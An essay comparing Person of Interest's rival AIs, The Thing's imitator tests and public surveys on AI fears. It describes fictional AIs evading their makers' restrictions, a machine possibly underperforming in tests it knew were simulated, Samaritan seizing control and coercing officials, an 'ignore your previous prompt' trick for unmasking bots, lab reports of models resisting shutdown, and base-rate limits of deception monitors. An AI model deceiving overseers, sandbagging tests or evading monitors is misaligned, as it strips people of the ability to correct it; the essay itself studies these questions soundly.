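Samaritan began as a rival project at the National Security Agency. Finch's former classmate Arthur Claypool developed it, and Congress ended the work once the Machine was ready. Decima later obtains the program. Decima's director, John Greer, is a former British spy who thinks people have ruined the world and should let an AI run it.

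Greer needs the government's surveillance feeds. A senator first lets him try Samaritan on New York's cameras for one day. io9's *Finch’s Greatest Vulnerability, on Person of Interest* recounts that Samaritan can't find Finch but does find Grace, his former fiancée, even though Decima lacks the hardware to run Samaritan's higher reasoning.

"Deus Ex Machina", which ended the third season in May 2014, shows how Greer gets permanent access. Vigilance, a violent group that campaigns for privacy, has kidnapped Finch and several officials and is putting the government on trial for mass surveillance. Decima's gunmen rescue the survivors, and the frightened officials let Greer switch Samaritan on with the national feeds. He reveals only afterwards that he invented Vigilance, because the Machine had prevented attacks so well that nobody saw a need for a second system until he manufactured a threat.

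Samaritan immediately starts to label people. The io9 review *Person of Interest Shows Us What Techno-Fascism Really Looks Like* notes that Samaritan marks them as "deviant" for looking at pornography, downloading pirated films or criticising the government, and draws up a list of deviants to kill. Root can't stop this, but she has tampered with some of its servers so that it will ignore seven people under new identities. In the last scene, Samaritan asks Greer for his commands, and Greer asks what Samaritan's commands are for him.

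People give Samaritan its power in this episode, so it doesn't have to deceive anyone or break out. A human commits the fraud, elected and appointed officials hand over the data, and Samaritan's operator then voluntarily gives up his authority. Its values may also have come from people, since the reviewer guesses that it built its moral code from what the government and Decima fed it.

### How the two machines differ

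The Machine tries to prevent particular acts of violence and otherwise leaves people to live as they like. Samaritan tries to remove the causes of disorder. During the fourth season it puts surveillance software on schoolchildren's computers, buys newspapers to get rid of troublesome journalists, and reorganises a small town's government to hide a factory for brain implants. In "Prophets" it rigs the election for governor of New York, then has the winner killed so that her deputy takes over. When the two AIs finally talk, through human representatives, they disagree about whether people are better off with free will or firm guidance.

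Most people in the fourth season don't notice Samaritan's interference, and Nussbaum suggests that some may be a little happier for it. One of Samaritan's recruits, a young woman who lost her parents in a senseless accident, argues that it can do enormous good. The writers let her make a serious case before they show what people lose under the order Samaritan imposes.

The contrast in openness is more confusing, because the series uses "open" to describe access to information. Samaritan is an open system whose operators can see everything it gathers, whereas the Machine is closed. But access to the data doesn't give the operators the ability to correct the AI. In an episode that io9's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI* reviews, the official known as Control demands to see a hard drive that her agents have seized. Samaritan's representative refuses and cuts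 off the government's supply of intelligence. The government has become so dependent on Samaritan that Control gives up the drive and agrees to continue the killings.

The Machine evades Finch's restrictions for years, yet it accepts his correction on the largest questions. Root secretly gives the Machine weapons against Samaritan but designs them to work only with Finch's permission. Near the end of the series, the Machine could release a virus to destroy both AIs, but it leaves the decision to Finch. This oversight is fragile because it depends on the Machine's continuing respect for one man.

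The two AIs also treat individuals differently. The Machine gives out a person's number so that somebody can find out what is happening to them, while Soave's *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine* describes Samaritan as classifying everyone as either an asset or a threat to its existence. The Machine is not harmless, though. In the finale, it hires snipers, who kill three corrupt police officers to save Reese and Fusco.

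Both machines are first controlled by people who misuse them. Officials use the Machine's numbers to order assassinations, and to keep the Machine secret, Control approved the bombing that killed Ingram. The reviewer of the episode about Samaritan's one-day trial concluded that Greer and the corrupt politicians were the true menace and that no AI could match them. That was a fair reading in the spring of 2014, but it fits the fourth season less well, because by then Greer takes orders from Samaritan.

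### A good AI against a bad one

In Person of Interest, the answer to a dangerous AI is another AI that someone has brought up with better values. In "Prophets", Root tells Finch that he is the difference between the two machines. Elsewhere she tells him that the Machine worked because he taught it that people mattered.

The story itself gives good reason not to rely on this, because a technical fault is enough to turn the Machine's values against the people it cares about, even though those values have not changed. In the fifth season, Finch and Root rebuild the Machine after Samaritan has almost destroyed it. In the episode "SNAFU", it comes back with a fault in its sense of time and experiences everything it has ever seen as happening today, including Reese's killings for the CIA and Finch's destruction of its 42 predecessors. It classifies its friends as threats, injures Root through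 her implant and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch repairs it by showing it the people they have saved together.

A kind AI may also lose. Finch runs small copies of the two programs against each other on an isolated laptop, and the Machine's copy loses more than ten billion simulated battles. The Machine later suggests that it lost because it knew the battles weren't real and that it had other options if it failed. If so, Finch can't learn from a test how it would fight a real battle. The Machine's side eventually wins with Ice-9, a stolen virus that kills both AIs and damages much of the world's computing. Samaritan sends a last copy of itself to a satellite, and a copy of the Machine follows and destroys it. Reese dies so that the Machine's upload can finish.

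Before Finch releases the virus, the Machine shows him a simulation of a world where he never built it. Samaritan still exists there and has no opponent. The simulation is the strongest argument for the writers' solution, because in it, refusing to build a good AI doesn't prevent a bad one. But it comes from the AI whose existence it justifies, and Finch can't check it. Greer also learned from the Machine's success that such a system could work, which led him to invent Vigilance. The series doesn't settle whether the Machine was a safeguard against Samaritan or one of the reasons Samaritan was switched on.

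In PopMatters, Nussbaum first objects to how Finch treats the Machine. Finch wants it to feel compassion, but for years he erases its memory and refuses to recognise it as a person. She compares him to Frankenstein, who also abandoned what he made. If the Machine can suffer, as the series strongly suggests, its upbringing is a poor model for producing a kind AI, and its kindness seems to come more from luck than from good method.

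She also complains that the writers never question the Machine's original purpose. In the show, terrorists would attack America constantly if the Machine didn't stop them, and its information is always accurate. Viewers therefore don't see what would happen to innocent people if such a system often named them by mistake. She finds the ending too neat as well, because destroying both AIs appears to return the world to normal. A new copy of the Machine then phones Shaw and resumes work with all its old power, this time without authorisation from any government or court.

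### What the makers said about AI

Nolan and his co-showrunner, Greg Plageman, came to AI through surveillance. Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that working out a person's motives would take a machine at least as clever as a person, so only artificial intelligence could really solve the government's problem. He thought such a machine was still a long way off, and was the part of the series that remained science fiction. His reasoning is debatable, because software can make predictions about people without understanding them, as the predictive policing that Hermann criticises does.

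The former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had revealed the agency's mass surveillance a few months before the interview. Truthdig's *This TV Show Predicted NSA Surveillance* pointed out that the first season had included a young whistleblower like him. Nolan played down the prediction, saying that careful newspaper readers already knew most of what Snowden revealed. Paley Center's *Person of Interest* quotes him as saying that reality had caught up with the series, so the third season would go further into science fiction, and Samaritan followed. A researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later interviewed Plageman and some of the cast at Comic-Con. The title of the resulting article, *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, compares AI to nuclear weapons.

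Nolan had read that the series was a defense of the surveillance state, and he called the idea ridiculous. He said that the writers wanted to pose questions, not answer them. But he also said that the series takes the surveillance state as a given and that nobody will undo it.

### A series about America after 11 September

That second remark supports the series' main academic critics. In *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction*, Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez (2016) studied the first four seasons using the sociologist Frank Furedi's work. Furedi argues that after the 2001 attacks, Western governments stopped asking how probable a disaster was and began to act on whatever was possible. People who think this way see themselves as vulnerable and look to others for protection.

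The two scholars find this attitude throughout the series. Anyone might be the enemy, since Finch doesn't know whether a number belongs to a victim or a killer. Ordinary people can do little for themselves, and most of the victims are terrified until Finch's team rescues them. The scholars count 16 victims and 7 aggressors among the first season's cases, and 20 victims and one perpetrator in the third.

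They accept that the writers criticise the government, with plots about police corruption, illegal detention and torture, but think the criticism is too timid to count as resistance. None of the main characters considers political action, and the one group that organises against surveillance turns out to be a fraud by Greer. The EFF researcher also disliked that plot, calling it "silly", but thought the series generally explained the EFF's concerns well to a popular audience.

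The argument about helplessness is convincing, and Nolan's own comments support it. The argument about suspicion is weaker because, by the scholars' own count, a stranger whose number comes up is far more likely to need help than to be dangerous, and in the third season is almost certain to need help. The scholars also claim that the series works towards shaping social attitudes, but they analyse only scripts, so they can't show that it changed viewers' minds.

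Other scholars give the show's politics more credit. Grondin and Hogue (2023), in *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, treat it as a cautionary tale about the future of the national security state. *Tales from the cyborg society* groups it with the Japanese series *Psycho-Pass* as a story about AIs that store private data for social control, and contrasts such stories with older ones in which machines threaten humanity. MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* takes a middle position, arguing that the series makes a fetish of data mining, because its heroes use it to save people, but that its picture of inescapable surveillance is far from comforting.

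### How many people watched

About 13.3 million Americans watched the first episode of *Person of Interest* in September 2011. The second season averaged 16.1 million viewers and was the fifth most popular programme of the American television year. Broadcasters in Canada, Australia and Britain also showed the series.

Fewer people watched the war between the AIs than the earlier episodes. The audience was largest in the second season, before Samaritan appeared, when most episodes were still crime stories that began with a tip from the Machine. The average audience fell to 14.1 million in the third season, 12.2 million in the fourth and 6.1 million in the fifth.

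| Episode | Date | US viewers on the night |
|---|---|---|
| First episode | September 2011 | 13.3 million |
| "Deus Ex Machina" | May 2014 | 11.0 million |
| "Prophets" | October 2014 | 9.4 million |
| "If-Then-Else" | January 2015 | 10.1 million |
| Final episode | June 2016 | 6.5 million |

Critics preferred the later seasons, and many consider "If-Then-Else" the best episode. People who write about the series therefore tend to remember it as a story about AI, whereas a viewer who stopped after two seasons would mainly remember a government that watches everyone and a helpful computer that identifies people in danger.

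## The Thing and the test for imitators

In *Person of Interest*, Finch could reject only the versions of the Machine that he caught. The men in the Thing stories have the same problem with each other, because any of them may be a copy that has not yet made a mistake. The creature is an alien, not an AI, but the stories are relevant because they show in unusual detail how a group might test for an imitator that is trying to stay hidden.

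### The versions of the story

In Campbell's *Who Goes There?*, 37 men share an Antarctic camp with an alien that has been frozen for 20 million years. The biologist, Blair, persuades the others to let him thaw it because he is sure no higher animal could survive freezing. It wakes, escapes and is partway through absorbing a sled dog when the men kill it. From the remains, Blair works out that the creature digests an animal, studies its cells and shapes its own cells to match. It then has enough flesh left over to do the same to another victim. Given time, the copy would look right even under a microscope. The creature also seems to read minds, so it can copy a man's habits and opinions. Blair thinks it would eventually have become "the population of the world".

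Campbell had already written about a shape-shifter in "Brain Stealers of Mars" (1936). According to Lagor, in *Aliens, Outsiders, and Things*, he wrote the novella when he realised that he could bring such a creature to Earth and develop the paranoia further. She also mentions that his mother had an identical twin who hated him, which led to confusing childhood encounters. Brown (2020), in *The Thing in the Ice*, reports another critic's claim that Campbell "basically rewrote" H. P. Lovecraft's Antarctic story *At the Mountains of Madness*, with far more faith in science.

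The 1951 film drops the imitation. Lagor explains that the special effects of the time couldn't show a shape-shifter, so the screenwriter, Charles Lederer, replaced it with a blood-feeding creature like Frankenstein's monster. Anyone can see what it is, so nobody needs a test. The main quarrel is between airmen who want to destroy it and a scientist who wants to talk to it. Murphy's remark that the characters must ask whether the creature is human suits the novella and the 1982 film much better than this one. Lupoff (2019), in *Richard A. Lupoff Reviews Frozen Hell by John W. Campbell, Jr*, calls all three films severely flawed but recommends the 1951 one.

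Carpenter's film restores the imitation and reduces the cast to twelve. The alien arrives at an American station in the form of a dog that two Norwegians are trying to shoot. The 2011 film shows what happened earlier at the Norwegian camp.

| Version | What the creature copies | How people identify it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novella, 1938 | Animals and people, including their thoughts | Blood serum, then a hot wire | The men destroy every copy they know of |
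| Film, 1951 | Nothing | By looking at it | Airmen electrocute it |
| Film, 1982 | Animals and people | A hot wire | The station burns, and neither survivor knows whether the other is human |
| Film, 2011 | Living tissue, but not metal | Tooth fillings | A copy escapes in the form of a dog |

The novella's ending is the most reassuring. The last copy has taken Blair's place in a locked shack and is half an hour from escaping with a flying device when the men break in. An albatross has just flown over, and McReady, who now leads the camp, wonders whether the creature has reached the bird. A colleague points out that the creature would hardly have kept building the device if it had.

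Carpenter remembered the ending as a question mark. In an interview reprinted on Sabzian's page for *The Thing*, he said he wanted something stronger, with two men freezing to death in the snow to save humanity. After a test screening, a young woman asked him which of the two was the Thing. He told her to use her imagination, and she said she hated that. The film failed in cinemas and found most of its admirers later.

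### The serum test and its hidden assumption

The first man suspected in the novella is Connant, a physicist who was alone with the creature when it woke. Somebody suggests asking him questions about physics. Dr Copper replies that nobody can set a trap for a creature that reads minds. He also argues, more generally, that a perfect imitation of Connant would do exactly what Connant would do. If he is right, the men can't tell whether Connant is human by watching his behaviour, however long they watch.

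Copper turns to a blood test. He injects a dog with repeated doses of human blood until the dog's blood reacts against it. He then separates the clear serum from a sample of the dog's blood and adds a few drops of the suspect's blood. White flecks should form if the suspect's blood is human, but not if it comes from any other animal. Investigators used the same method to tell whether a bloodstain came from a person or a chicken. They usually worked with rabbits, but a dog is bigger and needs more human blood, so Copper and the commander, Garry, both give some.

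Connant waits in a locked hut for six days. His blood produces the flecks, and he weeps with relief. Then Copper tries the serum on tissue from the dead monster, and flecks form again. The dog must have received monster blood as well as human blood, so at least one donor is an imitation.

The test depends on the donors being human. Copper can't check this, because the only test that could clear them is the one he is making with their blood. McReady repeats it on himself and sees the flecks, so he knows that at least one donor was human. The others learn nothing from this, because he can't prove that he is human either.

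The spoiled serum can still be used to test animals. It reacts to humans and monsters but not to real dogs or cattle, so any animal that reacts must be a copy. McReady takes the serum to the kennels. All the cattle and all the dogs except Copper's turn out to be copies.

Carpenter's film avoids the problem with the donors. Dr Copper proposes comparing everyone's blood with a supply that is clean because it was stored before the creature arrived. The test depends on nobody interfering with that supply, and somebody destroys it before he can start.

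### The hot wire

McReady gets the idea for a better test from the death of Kinner, the camp's cook. Kinner has been shouting prayers and hymns for hours when someone cuts his throat. He lies dead on the floor until the men approach with an electric prod, and then the body grows claws to defend itself. McReady concludes that every piece of the creature is a complete animal with its own will to live. Its blood is living tissue too, so once it leaves the body it becomes a separate creature and will try to save itself, even if that exposes the body it came from.

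McReady cuts each man's thumb, collects some blood in a tube and dips a hot platinum wire into it. Human blood only hisses. Garry's blood shrinks from the wire, struggles to get out of the tube and screams when McReady throws it into the stove.

This test needs no reference sample or trusted donor, but it works only if no piece of the creature will sacrifice itself for the rest. The copies in the room know what McReady is planning, and they would all pass if their blood could lie still and bear the pain of the wire.

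Campbell is careful about what each result proves. The first two men pass, but that means little because nobody has yet seen how an imitation's blood behaves, and McReady admits that his theory is still unproven. The third man, Dutton, fails and starts to grow fangs. From then on, witnesses see every failure confirmed, but they never get the same confirmation of a pass.

The wire test also reveals that Connant, whom the serum had cleared, and Clark, the dog handler who killed Kinner, are imitations. McReady had declared Clark the only man they knew to be human, because the men reasoned that a monster with only humans left to copy would not waste one by killing him. In Carpenter's film, by contrast, MacReady (as the name is now spelled) shoots Clark for coming at him with a scalpel, and Clark's blood then passes the test. In both stories the men treat violence as evidence of whether someone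 is human, and draw the wrong conclusion.

The filling test in the 2011 film has a different limitation. A metal filling shows that someone is human because the creature can't copy metal, but a person without one may also be human and never have needed a filling.

### How suspicion breaks up the group

The damage in the novella begins before anyone knows there is a second imitation. The men drift to one end of the room and leave Connant alone at the other, and he tells them he wishes they could see their own eyes. Blair wrecks the aircraft engines so nothing can leave. Copper compares Blair's likely next step to how farmers stop foot-and-mouth disease, by killing every animal that has been near a sick one. The men lock Blair up alone, which gives the copy that replaces him a week of privacy to build its flying device.

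Some of the suspicion is justified, since Connant and Garry really are imitations. The camp survives because the wire lets the men stop guessing.

The film is harsher. Garry is human, but he loses his authority because he had access to the destroyed blood. Then someone finds torn clothing with MacReady's name on it, and the others shut him out in a snowstorm. Deep Focus Review's *The Thing (1982)* describes them as a small mob that treats its misgivings as reasons, and calls suspicion the alien's most formidable weapon. MacReady holds them off with dynamite until another man collapses. By the time he thinks of the wire test, the men trust each other so little that he has to tie them up to carry it out.

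Brown quotes the film scholar Stephen Prince, who sees the story as a breakdown of "authority, friendship, and trust". Brown thinks such readings make the creature a mere device for studying people. For him the horror is that human knowledge fails when people meet something they can't classify. The two readings fit together better than he allows, because the men stop trusting each other when they run out of ways to know who is human.

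### Why a good test can be nearly useless

As far as a reader can tell, McReady's wire test is never wrong. Real tests are sometimes wrong, and how much a result means depends partly on the base rate, which is how common imitators were to begin with.

Suppose that three of twelve men are imitations, and that a test catches 90% of imitations but also wrongly flags 10% of humans. On average it flags 2.7 imitations and 0.9 of the nine humans, or 3.6 men in all. A flagged man therefore has a 75% chance (2.7 / 3.6) of being an imitation, which might justify locking him up but hardly justifies burning him.

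Suppose the same test is applied to a million conversations with an AI system, 100 of which are deceptive. A conversation is deceptive here if the system gives someone a false belief that serves its task or goal, whether or not it has anything like human intent. The test catches 90 of the 100 deceptive conversations, but it also flags 10% of the 999,900 honest ones, which is 99,990. Only 90 of the 100,080 flags are right, or about 0.1%.

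The test is exactly as accurate as it was before. Only the base rate has changed, from one in four to one in 10,000. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of imitators that the test catches and *f* the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, the general rule is:

probability that a flag is right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, innocent cases outnumber guilty ones so heavily that even with a small *f*, most flagged cases are innocent. For 75% of its flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about 3 in every 100,000 honest conversations, instead of 10,000.

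Testing the flagged conversations again helps if the second test makes different mistakes. McReady dips the wire into the first man's blood five times, but if something about that blood could produce a wrong result once, it would probably do so every time. Even if the second test's errors were completely independent of the first's, 81 deceptive conversations and 9,999 honest ones would still be flagged, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right.

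The flags have some value because a flagged conversation is about nine times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random, but somebody still has to read it. At five minutes each, the flagged conversations would take more than 8,000 hours to read. Many would remain doubtful afterwards, because a deceptive conversation doesn't visibly transform when examined, as the creature in The Thing does. These figures are all invented, but researchers have measured actual detection rates in laboratory tests of AI models.

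Stories about imitators usually have a very high base rate of imitators. At least 15 of the 37 men in Campbell's novella are copies, so suspecting everyone in that camp is sensible. A reader who is equally suspicious of every exchange with a chatbot may be unknowingly assuming the novella's base rate.

### Essays that read the film as a story about AI

In *Who Goes There?*, an essay for the Trylon cinema, Williams compares generative AI to the dog that the Americans let into their station. People have given these systems their photographs, music and private thoughts, and the systems use them to make copies. He calls this assimilation, though others call it symbiosis. He connects the film with the "Dead Internet Theory", the conspiracy theory that bots produce most of what happens online. He doesn't endorse the theory, but thinks its popularity reflects a real doubt about who wrote a given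 comment.

Williams also proposes a modern version of the hot wire. A person who suspects that an account is a bot can tell it to ignore its previous prompt and do something silly, and a bot may obey. He argues that the bot, like the creature, can't get around its basic programming, though he worries that later bots will. The trick is weaker than he suggests, because developers can train a model to disregard such messages from strangers, and a human may play along as a joke.

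Nerdist's *How THE THING Reflects Our Fears Now More Than Ever* (2025) is more concerned with deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings of people. It compares fact-checking and reverse image searches to the film's blood test, but adds that, unlike the Antarctic crew, we have no conclusive test. This describes the problem fairly, but the essay gives no source for its supporting figures, such as an average accuracy of 62% for people trying to spot deepfake images.

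Nerdist also claims that the film was already an allegory of AI in 1982, which is hard to accept. People have used the story as a narrative template, a familiar pattern for describing something new, for many other subjects. The extract from Mark Fisher on Sabzian compares the Thing to capitalism because both can absorb anything they touch. Deep Focus Review considers whether the Thing stands for McCarthyism or blind conformity. A creature with no shape of its own suits almost any fear, so the essays linking the film to AI show that two writers found it useful for expressing a worry about AI, but not that it caused the worry.

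The film does contain computers. One beats MacReady at chess, and he pours whisky into it. Blair uses another to estimate how fast the creature could take over the Earth, and the accurate answer frightens him into smashing the radio.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The creature kills the real Connant, takes his place, and hides what it is by talking like him. A language model that writes like a person usually hasn't replaced anyone, and its developers built it to imitate human text. Fluent, friendly writing is therefore not a sign that the model is hiding anything.

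The essays also combine two questions that need different tests. One is whether a person or a machine wrote a message, which is close to what McReady wants to know. The other is whether a system that everyone knows to be a machine is being honest, and even a perfect answer to the first question would not help answer this one.

The hot wire test has no obvious counterpart for language models. It works because every drop of the creature always tries to save itself, and nobody has found an equally reliable drive in language models. Some models have resisted being switched off in laboratory tests, but a test that depended on this would miss any system that deceived people for another reason.

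Copper's argument still applies despite these differences. A good enough imitation behaves exactly like the original, so a long record of good behaviour can't prove that a system is safe. McReady also hesitates to describe his plan aloud because the creature may be listening. Developers face a similar problem when they publish a test, because later models may learn from text that describes it.

In "Who Goes There?", the novella on which The Thing is based, Kinner asks whether he would know if he were a monster, and McReady tells him that he would. The film leaves this less clear. Deep Focus Review points to a moment when Norris, already a copy, winces as if something inside him has surprised him. If he doesn't know what he is, he has been deceiving his friends without meaning to.

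### The creature's side, and Campbell's own machines

In "The Things" (2010), the Canadian writer Peter Watts retells the events of Carpenter's film from the creature's point of view. The creature regards absorption as a kind of communion and is appalled to discover that each human lives and dies alone. By the end it wants to save people from this by force. It does everything it does in the film, but without hatred, which makes it resemble Samaritan more than HAL. The idea has a precedent in Campbell's novella, where Blair tells the others that they have no right to call the creature evil just because it is different. Norris answers that this one plainly was evil, and Campbell takes his side.

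Campbell also wrote about machines. Lagor identifies "Twilight" (1934) as the first story Campbell published as Don A. Stuart, the name he kept for his more thoughtful work. A time traveller describes a distant future in which machines still run the cities for people who have lost their curiosity. In "The Machine" (1935), a machine that looks after humanity leaves the Earth because people have come to depend on it too much. The danger in both stories is dependence on machines, which Butler described in 1863, rather than rebellion.

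As editor of *Astounding*, Campbell then shaped the careers of many other writers, including Asimov. Asimov said that Campbell first put the Three Laws of Robotics into words, in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell insisted that he had only picked them out of stories Asimov had already written. In those stories, manufacturers build the laws into every robot, so the characters begin by trusting it, and the plots are about how the laws misfire. The men in Campbell's story did not make the creature, so they can only test it, as they do with the hot wire. Developers of language models make their systems, but they cannot train in a law and be sure the model will follow it, so they have to test as well.

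## What people say in interviews and surveys

People often bring up films when they talk about AI, and they usually mention *The Terminator* most. HAL comes up occasionally. None of the five research teams that reported titles between 2019 and 2026 listed *Person of Interest* or *The Thing*. The researchers also asked what people expect AI to do, and the answers are mostly less dramatic than the films.

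### Sixty students imagine the future

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest. They wanted people without expert knowledge, so they left out science and engineering students and anyone who worked in IT. They interviewed half of the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025.

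The interviewers asked each student to imagine a good future and a bad one involving AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was. They asked separately what the student expected to happen. Separating the questions is useful because a student who describes a war against robots may only be imagining the worst, as asked, without expecting it.

Students easily imagined bad futures. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others named *The Matrix*, in which machines have subjugated humanity, or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand, assuming the interviewer knew the plot. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another described flames and people running from robots, then said this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know.

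Students found good futures harder to describe than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots to do the cooking and the dishes, but most said little about how people would live. The most common theme by far was that life would be easier. The only hopeful fiction they mentioned was *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Some described a good future in detail, drawing on games, news about AI, or the early scenes of films before anything goes wrong.

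Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap, meaning that people find bad AI futures easy to describe and good ones hard. More than half of the students said themselves that the bad future was easier to talk about. A smaller group said the good one was easier, but some of them seemed to be expressing a hope. One said he found it easier to imagine because he wanted it to happen.

The students' disasters involved conscious machines and collapsing civilisations, typically 100 to 200 years away, whereas their good futures looked like the present with better household appliances. Vicsek and Pinter worry that these visions leave out the problems in between, such as biased algorithms, which no equally famous story is about. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

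They attribute the gap to a shortage of hopeful stories, which is plausible. But good futures may be hard to describe whatever films people have seen, because a good society needs many things to go right at once, whereas a single failure can start a disaster. One student said that a world in which everyone is happy offers less drama, which would explain both the shortage of stories and the difficulty of inventing one. Interviews about AI alone can't separate these explanations. It would help to ask the same students about a technology with few famous films and see whether the gap is as wide.

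### Milder versions of the plots

Of the 60 students, two considered science fiction highly realistic, six called it entirely unrealistic, and nearly all the others thought it exaggerated something true. One student said that the films all have "a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified". The typical student expected the problem in the plot to occur in a milder form, and several said that the films raise real questions about control and dependence.

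A few students found the films so negative that they ended up with a more favourable view of AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. Eden warned that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. Vicsek and Pinter suggest the same based on their interviews, but they did not measure how often it happens.

Jenny Kitzinger, who studied British views of biotechnology, argued in 2010 that many people interpret science fiction in a sophisticated way, as Vicsek and Pinter report. Most of the people she studied did not take a film as a simple guide to what was likely to happen, and a frightening film did not necessarily turn them against the technology. In earlier focus groups, she and E. Hughes had found that people used fiction mainly as a metaphor or illustration. Her 2010 article criticises the use of "science fiction fears" to explain away public concern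 about risk. By that reasoning, a person who mentions "Terminator" may be raising a serious question about who controls a technology, which an official avoids answering by blaming the film.

The Budapest interviews support Kitzinger on what people expect. Vicsek and Pinter add that expectations are only part of the matter. A student can reject *The Terminator* as a prediction and still have no equally clear picture of a desirable future.

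The films' influence on the students is harder to judge. Of the 60 students, 52 said science fiction had influenced them. Fifty brought it up unprompted, including seven of the eight who did not say it had influenced them, although only 15 said they liked the genre. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Vicsek and Pinter conclude that such stories now circulate separately from the films, through jokes, memes and conversation. The interviews show that the stories are widely available, but not that they caused the students' worries.

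### Which titles people name

Four larger surveys, all from before ChatGPT, give some idea of how often people think of particular works.

In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults what first came to mind about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% mentioned science fiction.

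For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States that spring and asked them to describe AI in one word. The most common answer, from 37%, was a robot or android. Another 11% referred to a future technology, often by naming a fictional AI.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people online in Britain and asked how they would describe AI to a friend. Only 14 of the 622 who answered that question mentioned fiction.

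*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. The researchers asked respondents what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence".

| Study | Works or characters named | HAL or *2001* |
|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and Pinter | *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror* are prominent | Not reported |
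| Brewer and colleagues | *Terminator* or Skynet 35, *I, Robot* 15, *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* 12, *Star Trek* 5 | 10 people |
| Nader and colleagues | R2-D2 given as an example, no counts | Given as an example, no count |
| Cave and colleagues | *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* 6, *The Terminator* 2, *Star Trek* 2, *I, Robot* 1, *Star Wars* 1 | Nobody |
| Kelley and colleagues | A separate category for Skynet or *Terminator*, all other titles combined | Can't be counted |

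In the American survey with the clearest count, HAL was the first thing that came to mind for about one person in 200, a small share, but the film was already 52 years old.

The Thing's absence is unsurprising, because it is an alien. The absence of *Person of Interest* is more surprising, given its large American audience, though Brewer and colleagues listed only the most common titles, so one or two people may have named it. People still worry about the show's subject. In that survey, 39 people mentioned surveillance or "Big Brother", more than mentioned *Terminator*.

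The format of the question affects these counts. Five-sixths of the students in Budapest mentioned science fiction, against 11% in one American survey and 2% in the British one. The students talked for at least half an hour, and the interviewer asked them to imagine a terrible future, which encourages references to films. Most people write only a word or two in a survey box. The interviews probably show how many people can draw on such stories when they need them, while the surveys show how few think of them first.

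A person may also know a film well without thinking of it when someone mentions AI. Nader and colleagues gave people 15 titles, including *2001*, and asked how realistic and how positive their portrayals of AI were. About 44% called *2001* realistic and 35% unrealistic, compared with 35% and 49% for the *Terminator* films. Only 19% thought *2001* portrayed AI negatively, while slightly more thought the portrayal was positive and 46% thought it was mixed. These ratings are surprisingly mild for a film in which the computer kills four people. Some people may have judged it by reputation, or remembered HAL as the efficient assistant of the early scenes.

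### What people worry about

Cave and colleagues tested how people respond to eight common ideas about AI. Four are hopes, for immortality, ease, gratification and power over others, and each is paired with a fear. The hope for an easier life, for example, is paired with the fear of becoming unnecessary. Everyone who had heard of AI, about 85% of the sample, saw all eight statements in random order.

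People said which ideas they had come across in the media or in conversation. They then rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated its likelihood on a similar scale. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, and "excited" and "likely" mean 8 to 10.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make us over-reliant on machines and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
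| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Transform medicine so that we live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
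| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The third statement, which the researchers call Uprising, is the closest to the films. It worried 45% of people, and 30% thought it likely. Between 20% and 23%, depending on age, expected it to affect them in their lifetime. These figures show that fear of powerful machines is common. But the statement doesn't mention an attack, so someone could agree with it while thinking of a computer that makes better decisions than a bank manager.

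Only 20% of respondents had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, yet the idea worried 51%, as many as the best-known fear on the list. This counts against the view that people fear AI mainly because they have heard frightening stories about it. The comparison with jobs is less clear because the statement about replacing people also covers relationships, and the researchers acknowledge that this overlap may have confused some answers.

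When Nader and colleagues asked Americans what AI can do, about 51% chose replacing human jobs, 44% chose surveillance and 19% chose taking over the world. The question was about ability, so the answers don't directly measure fear. The researchers also held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas. They showed the groups clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001* and other films and asked about disasters, but the participants talked more about bias, privacy and surveillance.

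Kelley and colleagues found the same everyday concerns across eight countries. About 53% of people expected AI to cause more job losses, 52% expected less privacy and 46% expected weaker personal relationships. But 56% expected better healthcare, and 41% said the overall effect could be good or bad, depending on what happens.

Takeover is more prominent when people answer in their own words than when they choose from a list of dangers. Brewer and colleagues counted 260 people whose first thought was of AI as a Pandora's box, a technology with dangerous or uncontrollable effects. The largest group of these, 56 people, mentioned the end of the world or a takeover, while 39 mentioned surveillance and 38 mentioned job loss. Takeover may be the easiest danger to describe in a few words, and a list reminds people of other dangers they also take seriously.

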